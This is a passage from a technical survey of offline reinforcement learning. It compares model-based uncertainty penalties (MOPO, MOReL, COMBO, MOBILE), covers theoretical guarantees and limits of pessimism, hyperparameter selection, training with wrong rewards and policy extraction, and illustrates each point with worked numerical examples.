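The three penalties can differ a great deal. Suppose five models predict rewards of 8, 5, 4, 1 and −3 for C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. MOPO's u is 0.5, the largest distance is 11, and the ensemble's standard deviation is about 3.8. Suppose the models all predict 2 for B, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. With λ = 1 and MOPO's u, C has a value of 2.5 and B has a value of 1.5, so the policy picks C. With either of the other two penalties, C has a lower value than B, so the policy would not pick C.

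MOPO's choice also penalizes randomness that the models have learned correctly. If thousands of logged cases show that a drug gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, the predicted standard deviation is 5, and with λ = 1 the penalty cancels the drug's average reward of 5. This matters less on D4RL's locomotion tasks. Benechehab and colleagues point out that those simulators are deterministic, so the predicted noise can only reflect error in the model. They use a single model that predicts the next state one number at a time, with each prediction depending on the previous ones. With its predicted noise as the penalty, they report better D4RL scores than with ensembles.

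The evidence that the heuristic is good enough is fairly encouraging, but only for tasks like these. When Yu and colleagues replaced u with the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator, the average return on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data rose from 6,406 to 6,984. With no penalty, the average return was 6,409, about the same as with u, but the results varied more between runs.

The penalty mattered much more when the task differed from the one in the logged data. Yu and colleagues took the training history of a HalfCheetah agent that had learned to run, relabeled it with rewards for jumping while running, and trained MOPO on the result. They did the same for a four-legged robot, with rewards for running at 30 degrees to its original course. The table gives average returns.

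| | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Best episode in the log | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| SAC | −3,588 | −966 |
| Best of three policy-constraint methods | 1,070 | 2,333 |
| MOPO without the penalty | −981 | 19 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |

The jumping result strongly supports the idea that a model lets a policy go beyond its data. The margin for the ant is small, about one standard deviation across runs. When the course was 45 degrees off, MOPO nearly matched the best logged episode, but it failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

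On the standard datasets, MOPO did best where the data were varied. On Hopper's medium-replay data, it scored 67.5, against 0.9 for BRAC with a value penalty. On Walker2d's medium data, which come from one policy, MOPO scored 17.8 and BRAC scored 81.3. On Hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO scored 23.7 and behavior cloning scored 111.9. Yu and colleagues suspect that data with little variety in actions make it hard to learn a model that generalizes.

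### MOReL, COMBO and MOBILE

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year as MOPO, uses a hard cut-off. It ends the imagined episode with a large negative reward if the largest distance between any two models' predictions exceeds a threshold. In the five-model example, the distance for C is 11. With a threshold of 5 and a final reward of −20, C is worth −20 and the policy picks B. With a threshold of 12, the cut-off does not apply, and C keeps its average prediction of 3.

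The cut-off and the soft penalty differ most on paths with one uncertain step. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a penalty of 4 and no reward, but leads to a familiar state worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value in MOPO is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, so the policy may take it. MOReL ends the episode there if the disagreement is above its threshold. Yu and colleagues suggest that allowing such steps may be an advantage of the soft penalty. But ending the episode prevents MOReL's policy from making up for a badly wrong prediction with large imagined rewards later.

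COMBO (Yu and colleagues, 2021) avoids estimating the model's error. It mixes logged and imagined transitions and applies CQL's penalty to the mixture, which lowers values for state-action pairs from imagined runs and raises them for logged pairs. Within a single state, minimizing the loss with a table of values gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α · (ρ(a) − β(a)) / m(a)

where y is the Bellman target, ρ(a) is the share of imagined runs that choose a, β(a) is its share in the log and m(a) is its share in the mixture. Suppose half the mixture is imagined, and the imagined runs pick C 90% of the time and B 10%. With α = 1, C falls from 5 to 3, A rises from 1 to 3 and B rises from 2 to 3.33, so B comes out on top. With α = 0.5, C has a value of 4 and B only 2.67.

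In CQL, C has no target, so its value keeps falling, whereas in COMBO the model supplies a target of 5 for C. COMBO's penalty can lower C's value by at most 2, which is α divided by the imagined share of the mixture. If the model's prediction is too high by more than 2, C remains overrated. COMBO therefore still needs a decent model, although it does not need a separate measure of the model's error.

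MOBILE (Sun et al., 2023) penalizes disagreement about values. For each imagined state and action, every model in the ensemble predicts a next state, the critics estimate the value of each, and the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the resulting Bellman targets. Suppose five models predict next states worth 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, with no immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, the targets average 4.5 and have a standard deviation of 1.8, so a penalty weight of 1 lowers the target to 2.7. If the models instead predicted five different positions for a robot on an open floor, each worth 5, the standard deviation would be 0 and the target would stay at 4.5. MOPO might penalize the second case more, because its models' predictions of the robot's position are less certain.

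MOBILE's penalty is closer to G, the term in the telescoping lemma, because both measure differences between values rather than between states. But G uses the true values, while MOBILE has only the critics' estimates. If the critics overestimate the values of all five predicted states by the same amount, the standard deviation doesn't change, so the penalty doesn't correct the error.

### The edge of reach

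These methods are based on the assumption that errors in the learned model cause the problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in 2024 by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. Performance should have improved if the assumption were correct, but popular model-based methods failed completely.

The cause is the length of the imagined runs. MOPO's theorem assumes that the learner fully solves the penalized problem, which requires runs that continue to the end of the episode. In practice, a learned model's small errors build up from step to step, so these algorithms stop the runs after a few steps. The last state of a run appears as the next state in a Bellman target, but no update starts from it unless the log or another run also contains it.

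Suppose C gives no immediate reward and leads to a state w that is missing from the log, and imagined runs last one step. A perfect model predicts w correctly, so all predictions agree and the penalty is zero. But the target for C is 0.9 times the critic's value at w, and the critic has never trained on w. If the true value of w is −10 and the critic's guess is 10, the target is 9 instead of −9. Two-step runs would train the critic on w, but the targets for w would depend on the critic's untrained values at the states after w. Sims and colleagues call such states "edge-of-reach" states.

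This is also extrapolation error, but it comes from bootstrapping at the final states of model rollouts instead of at unseen actions in logged states, as in model-free learning. Since the policy is trained to maximize the critic, it learns to reach final states that the critic overrates, and the value estimates grow with nothing to correct them.

The result changes the explanation for why uncertainty penalties work. The models in a learned ensemble disagree most in states far from the logged data, which are often where runs end and the critic has no training. By lowering rewards there, the penalty keeps the policy away from states where the critic's estimates are bad. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier methods mainly addressed this problem, and model errors less. MOPO's own test with the true prediction error does not contradict them, because it changed only the penalty and kept the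 learned model, so the penalty could still steer the policy away from those states.

A more accurate model can make a method that penalizes model uncertainty perform worse, because the penalty shrinks while the critic's errors remain. Sims and colleagues propose applying pessimism to the critics instead, with an ensemble much like EDAC's that gives low values to states where the critics have not trained. This approach keeps working when the model becomes exact.

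### World models on real robots

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) later applied the same approach to a physical robot, the four-legged ANYmal D. Its model predicts the next measurement from the last 32 measurements and commands, which cover less than a second of movement, and feeds each prediction back in as input to simulate longer periods. Five output networks on top of one shared network make separate predictions. As in MOPO, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward, but the penalty is the variance of the five mean predictions, whereas MOPO uses the largest predicted standard deviation. PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, trains the policy on thousands of robots simulated by the model at once.

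In a test of long predictions, the model's error grew with each step, and the variance among its five outputs closely tracked that error. This close match is somewhat surprising because critics with shared layers failed in the mazes, but predicting the next state is ordinary supervised learning, without the feedback between a critic and its own targets.

Li and colleagues then varied the penalty weight λ on data from an expert walking policy. With λ at 0.5 or less, the imagined reward was high, but on the real dynamics the robot collided with things or could not walk at all, so the imagined reward would have misled anyone who could not test the policy there. With λ = 1, the robot walked, and with λ at 2 or more, it stood in place or made small, useless movements.

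They also compared methods on three simulated robots with four kinds of data. On a robot arm that has to reach a point, CQL and MOPO with its original SAC learner did about as well as their method. On the two walking robots, their method did clearly better, and the versions without a penalty led to collisions and falls. Varied data gave the best policies, though those from expert data were about as good.

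For the real robot, Li and colleagues collected about an hour of data, or 180,000 transitions, while an existing policy followed randomly chosen speed commands inside a safety boundary. They trained a policy on these data and ran it on the robot. They describe it as the first walking policy learned entirely from logged data with a model and deployed on hardware.

Their appendix qualifies this. The log came from an expert policy and contained no falls or collisions, so the model had to be accurate only in a narrow range of well-behaved states. The penalty kept the new policy inside that range, but it was not enough for fully stable learning. The real data also lacked labels for when the feet and knees touch the ground, which the reward calculation needs. Li and colleagues suggest adding simulated data that contain these labels, which would bring back the physics simulator that the method was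 meant to replace. They report no returns for the real robot, only a video, so the experiment shows that such a policy can walk but not whether it walks better than the policy that collected the data.

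## What pessimism guarantees and what no method can

MOPO and its successors subtract penalties that nobody can prove to be large enough. In a small problem, statistics provides a penalty that is provably large enough. Suppose a learner must choose between two drugs whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The log contains 1,000 patients who took an old drug, with an average reward of 0.6, and one patient who took a new drug, with a reward of 1. The new drug has the higher average.

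Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n such rewards is likely to be from the true mean. In the form that Jiang and Xie (2025) use in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, the distance is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For δ = 0.05, this distance is 0.04 for the old drug and 1.36 for the new one. Subtracting it from the average gives a lower confidence bound of 0.56 for the old drug and −0.36 for the new one. A pessimistic learner picks the option with the highest lower bound, which is the old drug.

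Both drugs are in the log, so a rule that allows every logged action would still let the learner pick the new one. For any log of 500 records or more, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem in which the best option makes up over 90% of the log, yet picking the option with the highest average has an expected loss of almost 0.3.

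### Why the pessimist's loss is bounded

Let b(a) be the distance for option a, and suppose that every true mean is within its distance of the logged average. To make all the bounds hold together, Rashidinejad and colleagues divide δ among the options, which lowers the two bounds to 0.55 and −0.48. The pessimist's option â then has a true reward of at least its own lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the lower bound of any other option a, which is at least r(a) − 2b(a). Therefore

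r(a) − r(â) ≤ 2 · b(a)

The drug chosen by the pessimistic method is at most about 0.09 worse than the old drug. This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the drug used for comparison, so adding other drugs that had each been tried by one patient would hardly change it.

The bound is useless when the comparison is with the new drug, because 2b(a) is more than the largest possible loss. If the new drug's true mean is 0.9, the pessimistic method still picks the old drug and loses 0.3. With one patient in a thousand getting the new drug, the log would need about 20,000 records before we could expect the new drug's lower bound to exceed the old one's. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

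Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step. At each step h, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state and subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a). If Γ_h is at least the error of that estimate for every state, action and step, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

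V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 · Σ over h of E[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ], along the path of the best policy

With a table of values, Γ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. Suppose the best policy's path has three steps, with 100, 100 and 4 records. The three penalties are proportional to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Raising the first two counts to 10,000 each cuts the sum only from 0.7 to 0.52, while raising the last count to 100 would cut it to 0.3.

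Jin and colleagues split the loss of a learned policy into parts. A valid penalty removes the part they call spurious correlation, which is the error along the learned policy's own path. Learning selected that path partly because chance errors in the log made it look better than it was. The loss from uncertainty along the best policy's path remains, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid it in general when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For any algorithm, there is some problem and log where the loss is at least a constant times the sum of uncertainties along the best policy's path. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor that grows with the number of features and steps.

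### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

To turn these results into sample sizes, theorists summarize how well a log covers a policy in one number, the coverage coefficient (also called the concentrability coefficient):

C_π = largest value over all (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d_π(s, a) is the share of π's discounted visits that go to the pair (s, a), and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the data. Considering only s1 in the three-action example, a policy that always chooses B has a coefficient of 1/0.5 = 2. If B made up only 10% of the log, the coefficient would be 10. A policy that always chooses C has an infinite coefficient.

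Single-policy coverage requires a finite coefficient only for the policy used for comparison, usually the best one, while all-policy coverage requires one for every policy. The toy log fails all-policy coverage because it lacks C, even though the best policy never takes C. The usual guarantees for a learner that maximizes its estimates require all-policy coverage, since nothing stops the learner from choosing C. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the move from all-policy to single-policy coverage as a gradual weakening of assumptions over recent years.

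*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a paper on reward learning, compares the two kinds of guarantee for one-step decisions. Its pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty of ε · √(C(π) − 1) from a policy's estimated reward, where ε is the size of the estimation error and C(π) is the policy's coverage. The penalty for always choosing B is ε in s1, and would be 3ε if B made up 10% of the log. The policy the rule selects has a reward at most 2ε · √(C* − 1) below the best policy's, where C* is the best policy's coverage. But the user must know ε and the coverage of every candidate policy, which the paper acknowledges makes the rule difficult to implement.

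Covering states and actions is much easier than covering whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, in which the behavior policy picks at random. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the policy being evaluated always picks the same action. Importance sampling, which reweights complete episodes, learns only from episodes that match all 20 choices, about one in a million. A critic can use every step on which the logged action matches, which is half of them, so the coverage coefficient is 2.

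Assumptions about the critic can further reduce how much the data must cover. If the reward were a linear function of the dose, the logged doses of one and two units would determine the line, so a dose of five would be covered too. Jiang and Xie's version of the coefficient for linear critics is 2 for B and 50 for C, compared with infinity for a tabular critic. But C's reward is actually −10, so the linearity assumption is false and the coefficient of 50 provides no guarantee.

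### Pessimism over whole value functions

Penalizing each state and action separately can be too severe because it takes the worst case everywhere at once. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to state u or state v with equal probability, and two value functions fit the log equally well. One gives u a value of 1 and v a value of 3, and the other reverses these values. The lowest value in each state is 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, using the lowest values gives the action a value of 0.9. But under either function the action is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

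*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by being pessimistic only at the start of the episode. For each policy, the method collects all the candidate value functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the logged data. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives to the initial state, then picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, the score is based on 1.8.

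If the log covers a policy π with a coefficient of C_π, the learned policy falls short of π by at most an amount proportional to

( V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( C_π · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

plus a term for imperfect function classes. V_max is the largest possible value, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. A separate term covers comparison policies that leave the data. It is small if all the functions in the set agree about what happens there.

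This version of the algorithm takes too much computation to run, because it searches over every policy and value function. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version with a slightly weaker guarantee.

### How much data any method needs

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, in a one-step choice with C* of at least 2, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of √(C*/N) from N records. The log contains about N/C* records of the best option, too few to distinguish it from a competitor whose value differs by less than this. If the best option makes up 1% of the log, reducing the loss to 0.1 takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 records. Picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound achieves the √(C*/N) rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

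Picking the most frequent option can do better than pessimism if the best option makes up more than half the log. With C* = 1.5 and 100 records, its expected loss is at most 0.003, while the pessimistic rate √(C*/N) is about 0.12. A learner that doesn't know the quality of its log cannot safely rely on this method. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal for both good and bad logs in this one-state problem. With two or more states, pessimism is close to optimal for every C*. For C* below 2, copying the most frequent action can still lose at least C* − 1 however large the log gets.

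For sequences of decisions with S states and rewards between 0 and 1, the minimum loss is on the order of

S / ((1 − γ)² · N) + √( S · (C* − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ · N) )

For expert data, C* is 1 and the second term is zero, so the loss can fall in proportion to 1/N. With 100 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.9, reducing the loss to 1 (the largest possible return is 10) takes about 100,000 records, ignoring constants. The guarantee for Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm requires about 20 million. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* reports that later work has determined the minimum number of records for model-based methods.

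### When good coverage is not enough

These bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for camera images or a robot's joint angles, where the learner has to generalize. A natural assumption there is realizability, which means that the critic can represent the true value function. Realizability is enough for ordinary prediction, but Jiang and Xie give a classic example from 1996 in which repeatedly fitting a critic to Bellman targets fails despite it, even with unlimited data.

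The example resembles the one-weight critic, which values x at w and x* at 2w. Suppose the log contains x and x* equally often, both lead to x*, and all rewards are 0. The true values are 0, which the critic represents with w = 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 1.8w at both points. The best fit to these targets is a weight of 1.08w, so the weight grows 8% each round.

The critic fails because only w = 0 gives x and x* the same value, so it cannot represent the intermediate targets. A function class is Bellman complete if it can represent the Bellman target computed from any of its own functions. Xie and colleagues' guarantee assumes completeness as well as realizability. A bigger network does not necessarily help, because every added function brings a new target to represent. In the example, the class containing only w = 0 is complete, and expanding it to all weights makes it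 incomplete.

A better algorithm might avoid this divergence, but three later results apply to every algorithm. In 2020, Wang, Foster and Kakade showed that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the value of every policy is linear in known features and the log covers all feature directions about equally. In their construction, the policy passes through states missing from the log, whose values are a fixed multiple of those of the logged states, and this multiple compounds at every step. If the multiple is 2 and there are 20 steps, a reward of one millionth at the end makes a difference of about 1 at the start, and detecting that reward takes about 10¹² records.

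Zanette proved in 2021 that offline learning can require an amount of data exponential in the number of features, even if every record shows the exact reward and transition and the set of records is the best anyone could have chosen in advance. Each hard problem has a hidden direction in a high-dimensional ball, and only actions in a narrow region around that direction reveal it. The number of such regions grows exponentially with the dimension, so any set of records that is not exponentially large misses some of them. An online learner can solve these problems with far less data.

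The logs in Wang and colleagues' construction lack states that the policy visits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed in 2021 that learning can fail even when the log covers the states and actions that every policy visits. Their problems have two actions and only two candidate value functions, one of them correct, yet the number of records any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The start leads to one hidden group of intermediate states, and the log mixes this group with states that no policy can reach. To tell them apart, an algorithm needs a record of entering a particular state and another of leaving the same state. With a million intermediate states and 100 records of each kind, the chance that any state appears in both is about 1%.

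These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. But the worst cases rule out a general guarantee based only on good coverage and a critic that can represent the right answer. A general guarantee needs a stronger assumption, such as completeness.

### What the theorems leave out in practice

Jin and colleagues' theorem applies only if the penalty is at least as large as the error. In the tabular case, Hoeffding's inequality provides such a penalty. No comparable result gives a usable one for neural networks in general, and Xie and colleagues write that reliable uncertainty estimates are highly nontrivial to obtain for general function classes. Disagreement among an ensemble's critics does not guarantee a large enough penalty, because the critics can all agree on a wrong value. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) describes its penalty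 as an algorithmic adjustment that would count as a valid lower confidence bound only with an additional calibration result. The paper's bound on the policy's loss does not need that result because it counts the penalty as one source of loss, along with missing coverage and errors in the estimated values.

Avoiding uncertainty estimates does not make the guarantees useful at realistic sizes. In Xie and colleagues' theorem, the set of allowed functions includes every function whose squared Bellman error on the log is at most about 139 · V_max² · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a million records (n), δ = 0.05 and only 24 million pairings of value functions and policies (|F||Π|), which is tiny for neural networks, this limit is about 28. The set therefore includes functions that violate the Bellman equation by 5 at a typical step, five times the largest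 reward.

The theorems also assume that the log comes from the real problem. Jin and colleagues let the data collector choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but require the recorded rewards and next states to follow the true rules of the environment. Suppose a hospital records every discharge as a recovery, so the old drug's recorded average is 0.6 when its true average is 0.2. With 1,000 patients, the lower bound is 0.56, and with 100,000 it is about 0.596. More data brings the lower bound closer to the wrong average, and the penalty is smallest for the drug with the most false records.

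Correct records can mislead in the same way if the log omits something that influenced the decisions. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody wrote that down, the drug's average reward in the log is higher than it would be for patients in general. Coverage coefficients and confidence bounds do not detect this error, because they depend on how often an action appears in the log and how its recorded rewards vary.

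## Setting the strength of the constraint, and what still limits performance

Every method described so far has at least one setting that controls how much it copies the logged actions versus relying on its own estimates. In TD3+BC it is the weight λ on the critic's value, in conservative Q-learning (CQL) the penalty weight α, in implicit Q-learning (IQL) the expectile τ and the imitation weight k, and in MOPO the size of the penalty on model error. Theory gives usable values only for small problems, so practitioners have to choose them for larger ones.

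No calculation on the log can show which λ is better. In the drug example, TD3+BC with the straight-line critic picks B for λ = 1 and C for λ = 7. With λ = 7 the policy earns −10. In a second world where C really does pay 5, the same policy would earn 5, but the log would be identical because nobody takes C in either world.

Researchers with a simulator can choose the strength of the constraint by running the resulting policies. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested five offline algorithms with up to four settings per dataset, ran each resulting policy in the simulator and kept the best. One of the algorithms, ATAC, trains the policy against a critic that is as pessimistic about it as the data allow. On Hopper, the best value of ATAC's main coefficient was 0.1 for expert data and 100 for random data, a thousandfold difference for the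 same robot.

Even with a simulator, tuning can lead to a poor choice of setting. Another of the algorithms was PSPI, the practical version of Xie and colleagues' Bellman-consistent method. In one Hopper experiment, its best setting averaged 101.1 over the two training runs used for tuning, but 58.8 over ten new runs.

### Judging a policy from the log

Without a simulator, one can use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that another policy produced. Fitted Q evaluation, for example, trains a new critic for the finished policy on targets r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ comes from that policy. For the policy that picks C, the target for s0 is 0.9 times the new critic's value for C. If the new critic is also a straight line through A and B, that value is again 5, and the estimated return is 4.5. The estimate for the policy that picks B is 1.8, so the evaluation ranks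 the worse policy higher. Testing the policy in a learned model of the environment has the same weakness.

Importance sampling estimates a policy's value without a critic. It weights each logged episode by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the policy that collected the data. For the policy that picks B, episodes with B get a weight of 2 and episodes with A get a weight of 0, so the estimate is 0.9 × ½ × 2 × 2 = 1.8, which is correct. For the policy that picks C, every weight is 0, so the estimate is 0, which happens to rank C below B here. If the rewards for A and B had been −1 and −2, the estimate of 0 would have made C look best.

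Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by correcting a critic's value with weighted logged outcomes. No logged outcome has any weight for C, so the critic's value of 5 for C goes uncorrected. All these estimators work better for policies that stay near the data, but a user who considers only such policies can't tell whether a looser constraint would have done better.

Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate also favors overestimated candidates, just as maximizing over a critic's values favors overestimated actions. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the chosen one ranked first because its estimate was too high.

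In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine and colleagues found that the algorithms were not robust to their settings, and that how well offline selection worked depended heavily on which algorithm produced the candidates and how its values were estimated. When they controlled both factors carefully, they could rank the candidates reliably and pick one close to the best. This is more encouraging than the three-action example, probably because their candidates did not all depend on actions as badly misjudged as C. But their evidence comes from simulated tasks, where they could check the ranking afterwards.

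*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) proposes reporting how a method's score depends on the number of policies the user can try. The ranking of methods can change with that number. In the hammer results with expert data, IQL was well ahead of ReBRAC when the user could try one policy, but slightly behind when the user could try five. A hospital is closer to the first case, and arguably cannot try even one policy.

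### Policies trained on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores reflect how well an algorithm uses the rewards in the log. They trained each algorithm on D4RL's locomotion data with the true rewards, with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, and with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They evaluated every policy on the true reward. The table gives normalized scores on Hopper.

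| Data and algorithm | Average in log | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ATAC | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Medium, ATAC | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium, IQL | 44.3 | 53.3 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Medium, CQL | 44.3 | 53.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Medium-replay, ATAC | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

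On the medium data, ATAC did better with each of the wrong rewards than with the right ones, and far better than behavior cloning, so imitation alone cannot explain the result.

Li and colleagues attribute it to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner assigns very low values to anything outside the logged data, so it prefers actions that keep it inside that data for a long time, a preference they call a survival instinct. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so long episodes are mostly good ones, and a policy that can stay in familiar states for a thousand steps has to be hopping.

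Suppose the true reward is 1 for every step upright, but the learner is trained on the negated reward, −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever is then worth −100. ATAC's training targets in these experiments could go as low as −200, so a learner that expects a value near −200 outside the data still prefers to hop.

This result depends on Li and colleagues having removed the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d fell from the data for the runs with wrong rewards. If the log had contained falls, a fall after ten steps would have ended the run of −1s and been worth about −9.6, so falling would have been the better choice. Without any example of a fall, the learner had reason to avoid falling. In a control with the true rewards and no falls, ATAC scored 88.1 on the medium data, close to its original 84.8, so deleting the falls did not by itself explain its good results. IQL and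 CQL depended much more on those transitions. On medium-replay data, deleting them cut IQL's score from 61.0 to 6.1 and CQL's from 79.7 to 4.4, even with the true rewards.

The tuning also weakens the claim that these policies needed no correct reward. Li and colleagues chose the settings separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, using the true score in the simulator. The true reward therefore had some influence on every policy in the table, although a choice among at most four settings provides too little information to teach a robot to hop.

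The effect was not universal. The medium-replay data come from many different policies, so there are many ways to stay within the logged data, and the learner needs the reward to tell them apart. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so survival does not indicate how good a policy is. With wrong rewards, most algorithms at best matched the log or the cloned policy on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah's medium data, CQL scored 57.2 with the true rewards and about 43 with any of the wrong ones. CQL also failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d.

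Li and colleagues measure how much the data alone contribute by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst of the three wrong-reward results. With the best return scored as 100, ATAC's result on Hopper's medium data gives 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, and its result on medium-replay gives about 1.9. Running the wrong-reward test alongside the ordinary one would show which benchmark scores reflect the use of rewards. Many published comparisons on Hopper do not separate the effect of the rewards from that of the data.

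The same reasoning suggests that deleting the unsafe transitions and training as usual should produce safe behavior. On 16 simulated safety datasets, ATAC trained this way stayed within the cost limit on 9, compared with 7 for the best specialized algorithm chosen separately for each dataset. Both are poor results for a safety method. Pessimism can also preserve unwanted behavior. If a hospital's doctors undertreated one group of patients, training on the same records with a better reward may not correct this, because the alternative treatments are missing from the data.

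Even if staying near the data explains part of its success, offline reinforcement learning can do significantly better than behavioral cloning, or plain imitation, when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy, as Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. On long tasks, they show that it can even do better with sufficiently noisy data than cloning does with expert data. One reason is that mistakes add up. A clone that copies a 10% error rate gets through 20 decisions without an error only 12% of the time, while a critic can learn from the logged errors which actions to avoid. Offline reinforcement learning compares less favorably when the expert rarely errs and more demonstrations are easy to collect.

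### What happens after the critic has learned

Much offline RL research tries to make the critic more accurate. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether the critic is still the main limit on performance. They used methods such as IQL that train a critic without a policy, which let them pair one critic with several ways of extracting a policy from it. They also varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately, in 15,488 training runs over eight environments.

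The comparison covers three ways to get a policy from IQL's critic. The first is weighted imitation, IQL's usual method. The second is a TD3+BC-style objective that follows the critic's gradient and adds an imitation term. The third draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest critic value. The table gives average scores over all the data sizes.

| Task | Weighted imitation | Critic's slope plus imitation | Best of several samples |
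|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Ant, large maze, many goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant, large maze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper, D4RL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Extracting the policy by following the critic's gradient performed about as well as weighted imitation, or better, in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic. The single-goal ant maze was an exception because the harder part there was learning values from rare rewards over long routes.

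Weighted imitation is limited partly because a few transitions can dominate training. A transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so the policy learns mostly from a small part of the log and overfits it. Weighted imitation also cannot go beyond the range of the logged actions. If the logged doses are one and two units, the average it learns lies between them, even if 2.2 units would be better. Following the critic's slope can move the policy to 2.2, but it can also move it to C, so the strength of the imitation term matters again.

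The best strength also depends on the data. In the ant maze with many goals, the result depended mainly on how much data the policy had when imitation was strong, and on how much the critic had when it was weak. An intermediate strength did well across the whole range of data sizes, including with only 100,000 transitions. Park and colleagues found this strength by running the policies, as they did when tuning every entry in their comparison. Their advice to always follow the critic's slope is therefore safest for people who can test the resulting policy.

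A policy can also perform poorly because, when it runs, it reaches states unlike those in the log. Park and colleagues measured how far a learned policy's actions were from an expert's on the training states, on held-out states from the same log, and on the states the policy itself reached. They then let IQL continue learning online in six D4RL tasks. In many of them, the error on logged states hardly changed, while the error on the policy's own states fell and the score rose. The policies had little room to improve on familiar states but did badly on unfamiliar ones, which a constraint on actions in logged states does not address.

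Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while collecting logs. The noisier logs, which were more varied, generally led to better policies, although the logged actions were worse. This agrees with earlier results from Yarats and colleagues on exploratory data. It conflicts somewhat with Li and colleagues' finding that diverse data make a learner more sensitive to bad rewards, but both can be true because noise helps if the rewards are right.

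For users who cannot collect more data, Park and colleagues propose nudging each action along the critic's slope when the policy runs:

a ← a + β · (slope of Q at a)

Here β is a step size, not the behavior policy. With the straight-line critic and β = 0.2, a dose of two units becomes 2.2. This adjustment took one extra line of code and improved results on many tasks, as did a version that keeps training the policy on the states it reaches. Both rely on the critic being accurate in unfamiliar states. A small step limits the damage if the critic is wrong, but someone still has to choose β.

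These experiments used critics that never evaluate unseen actions, so extrapolation error was under control from the start. The results therefore do not show that the problem has gone away.

### Long tasks and a billion transitions

If unfamiliar states are the difficulty, a much larger dataset ought to help. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four of the hardest tasks in OGBench. The tasks are rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, two button puzzles, and moving a simulated humanoid through a giant maze. To remove most other obstacles, the researchers gave the learner exact positions instead of camera images, made sure the data covered the necessary behavior, and left out test goals that might require behavior outside the data.

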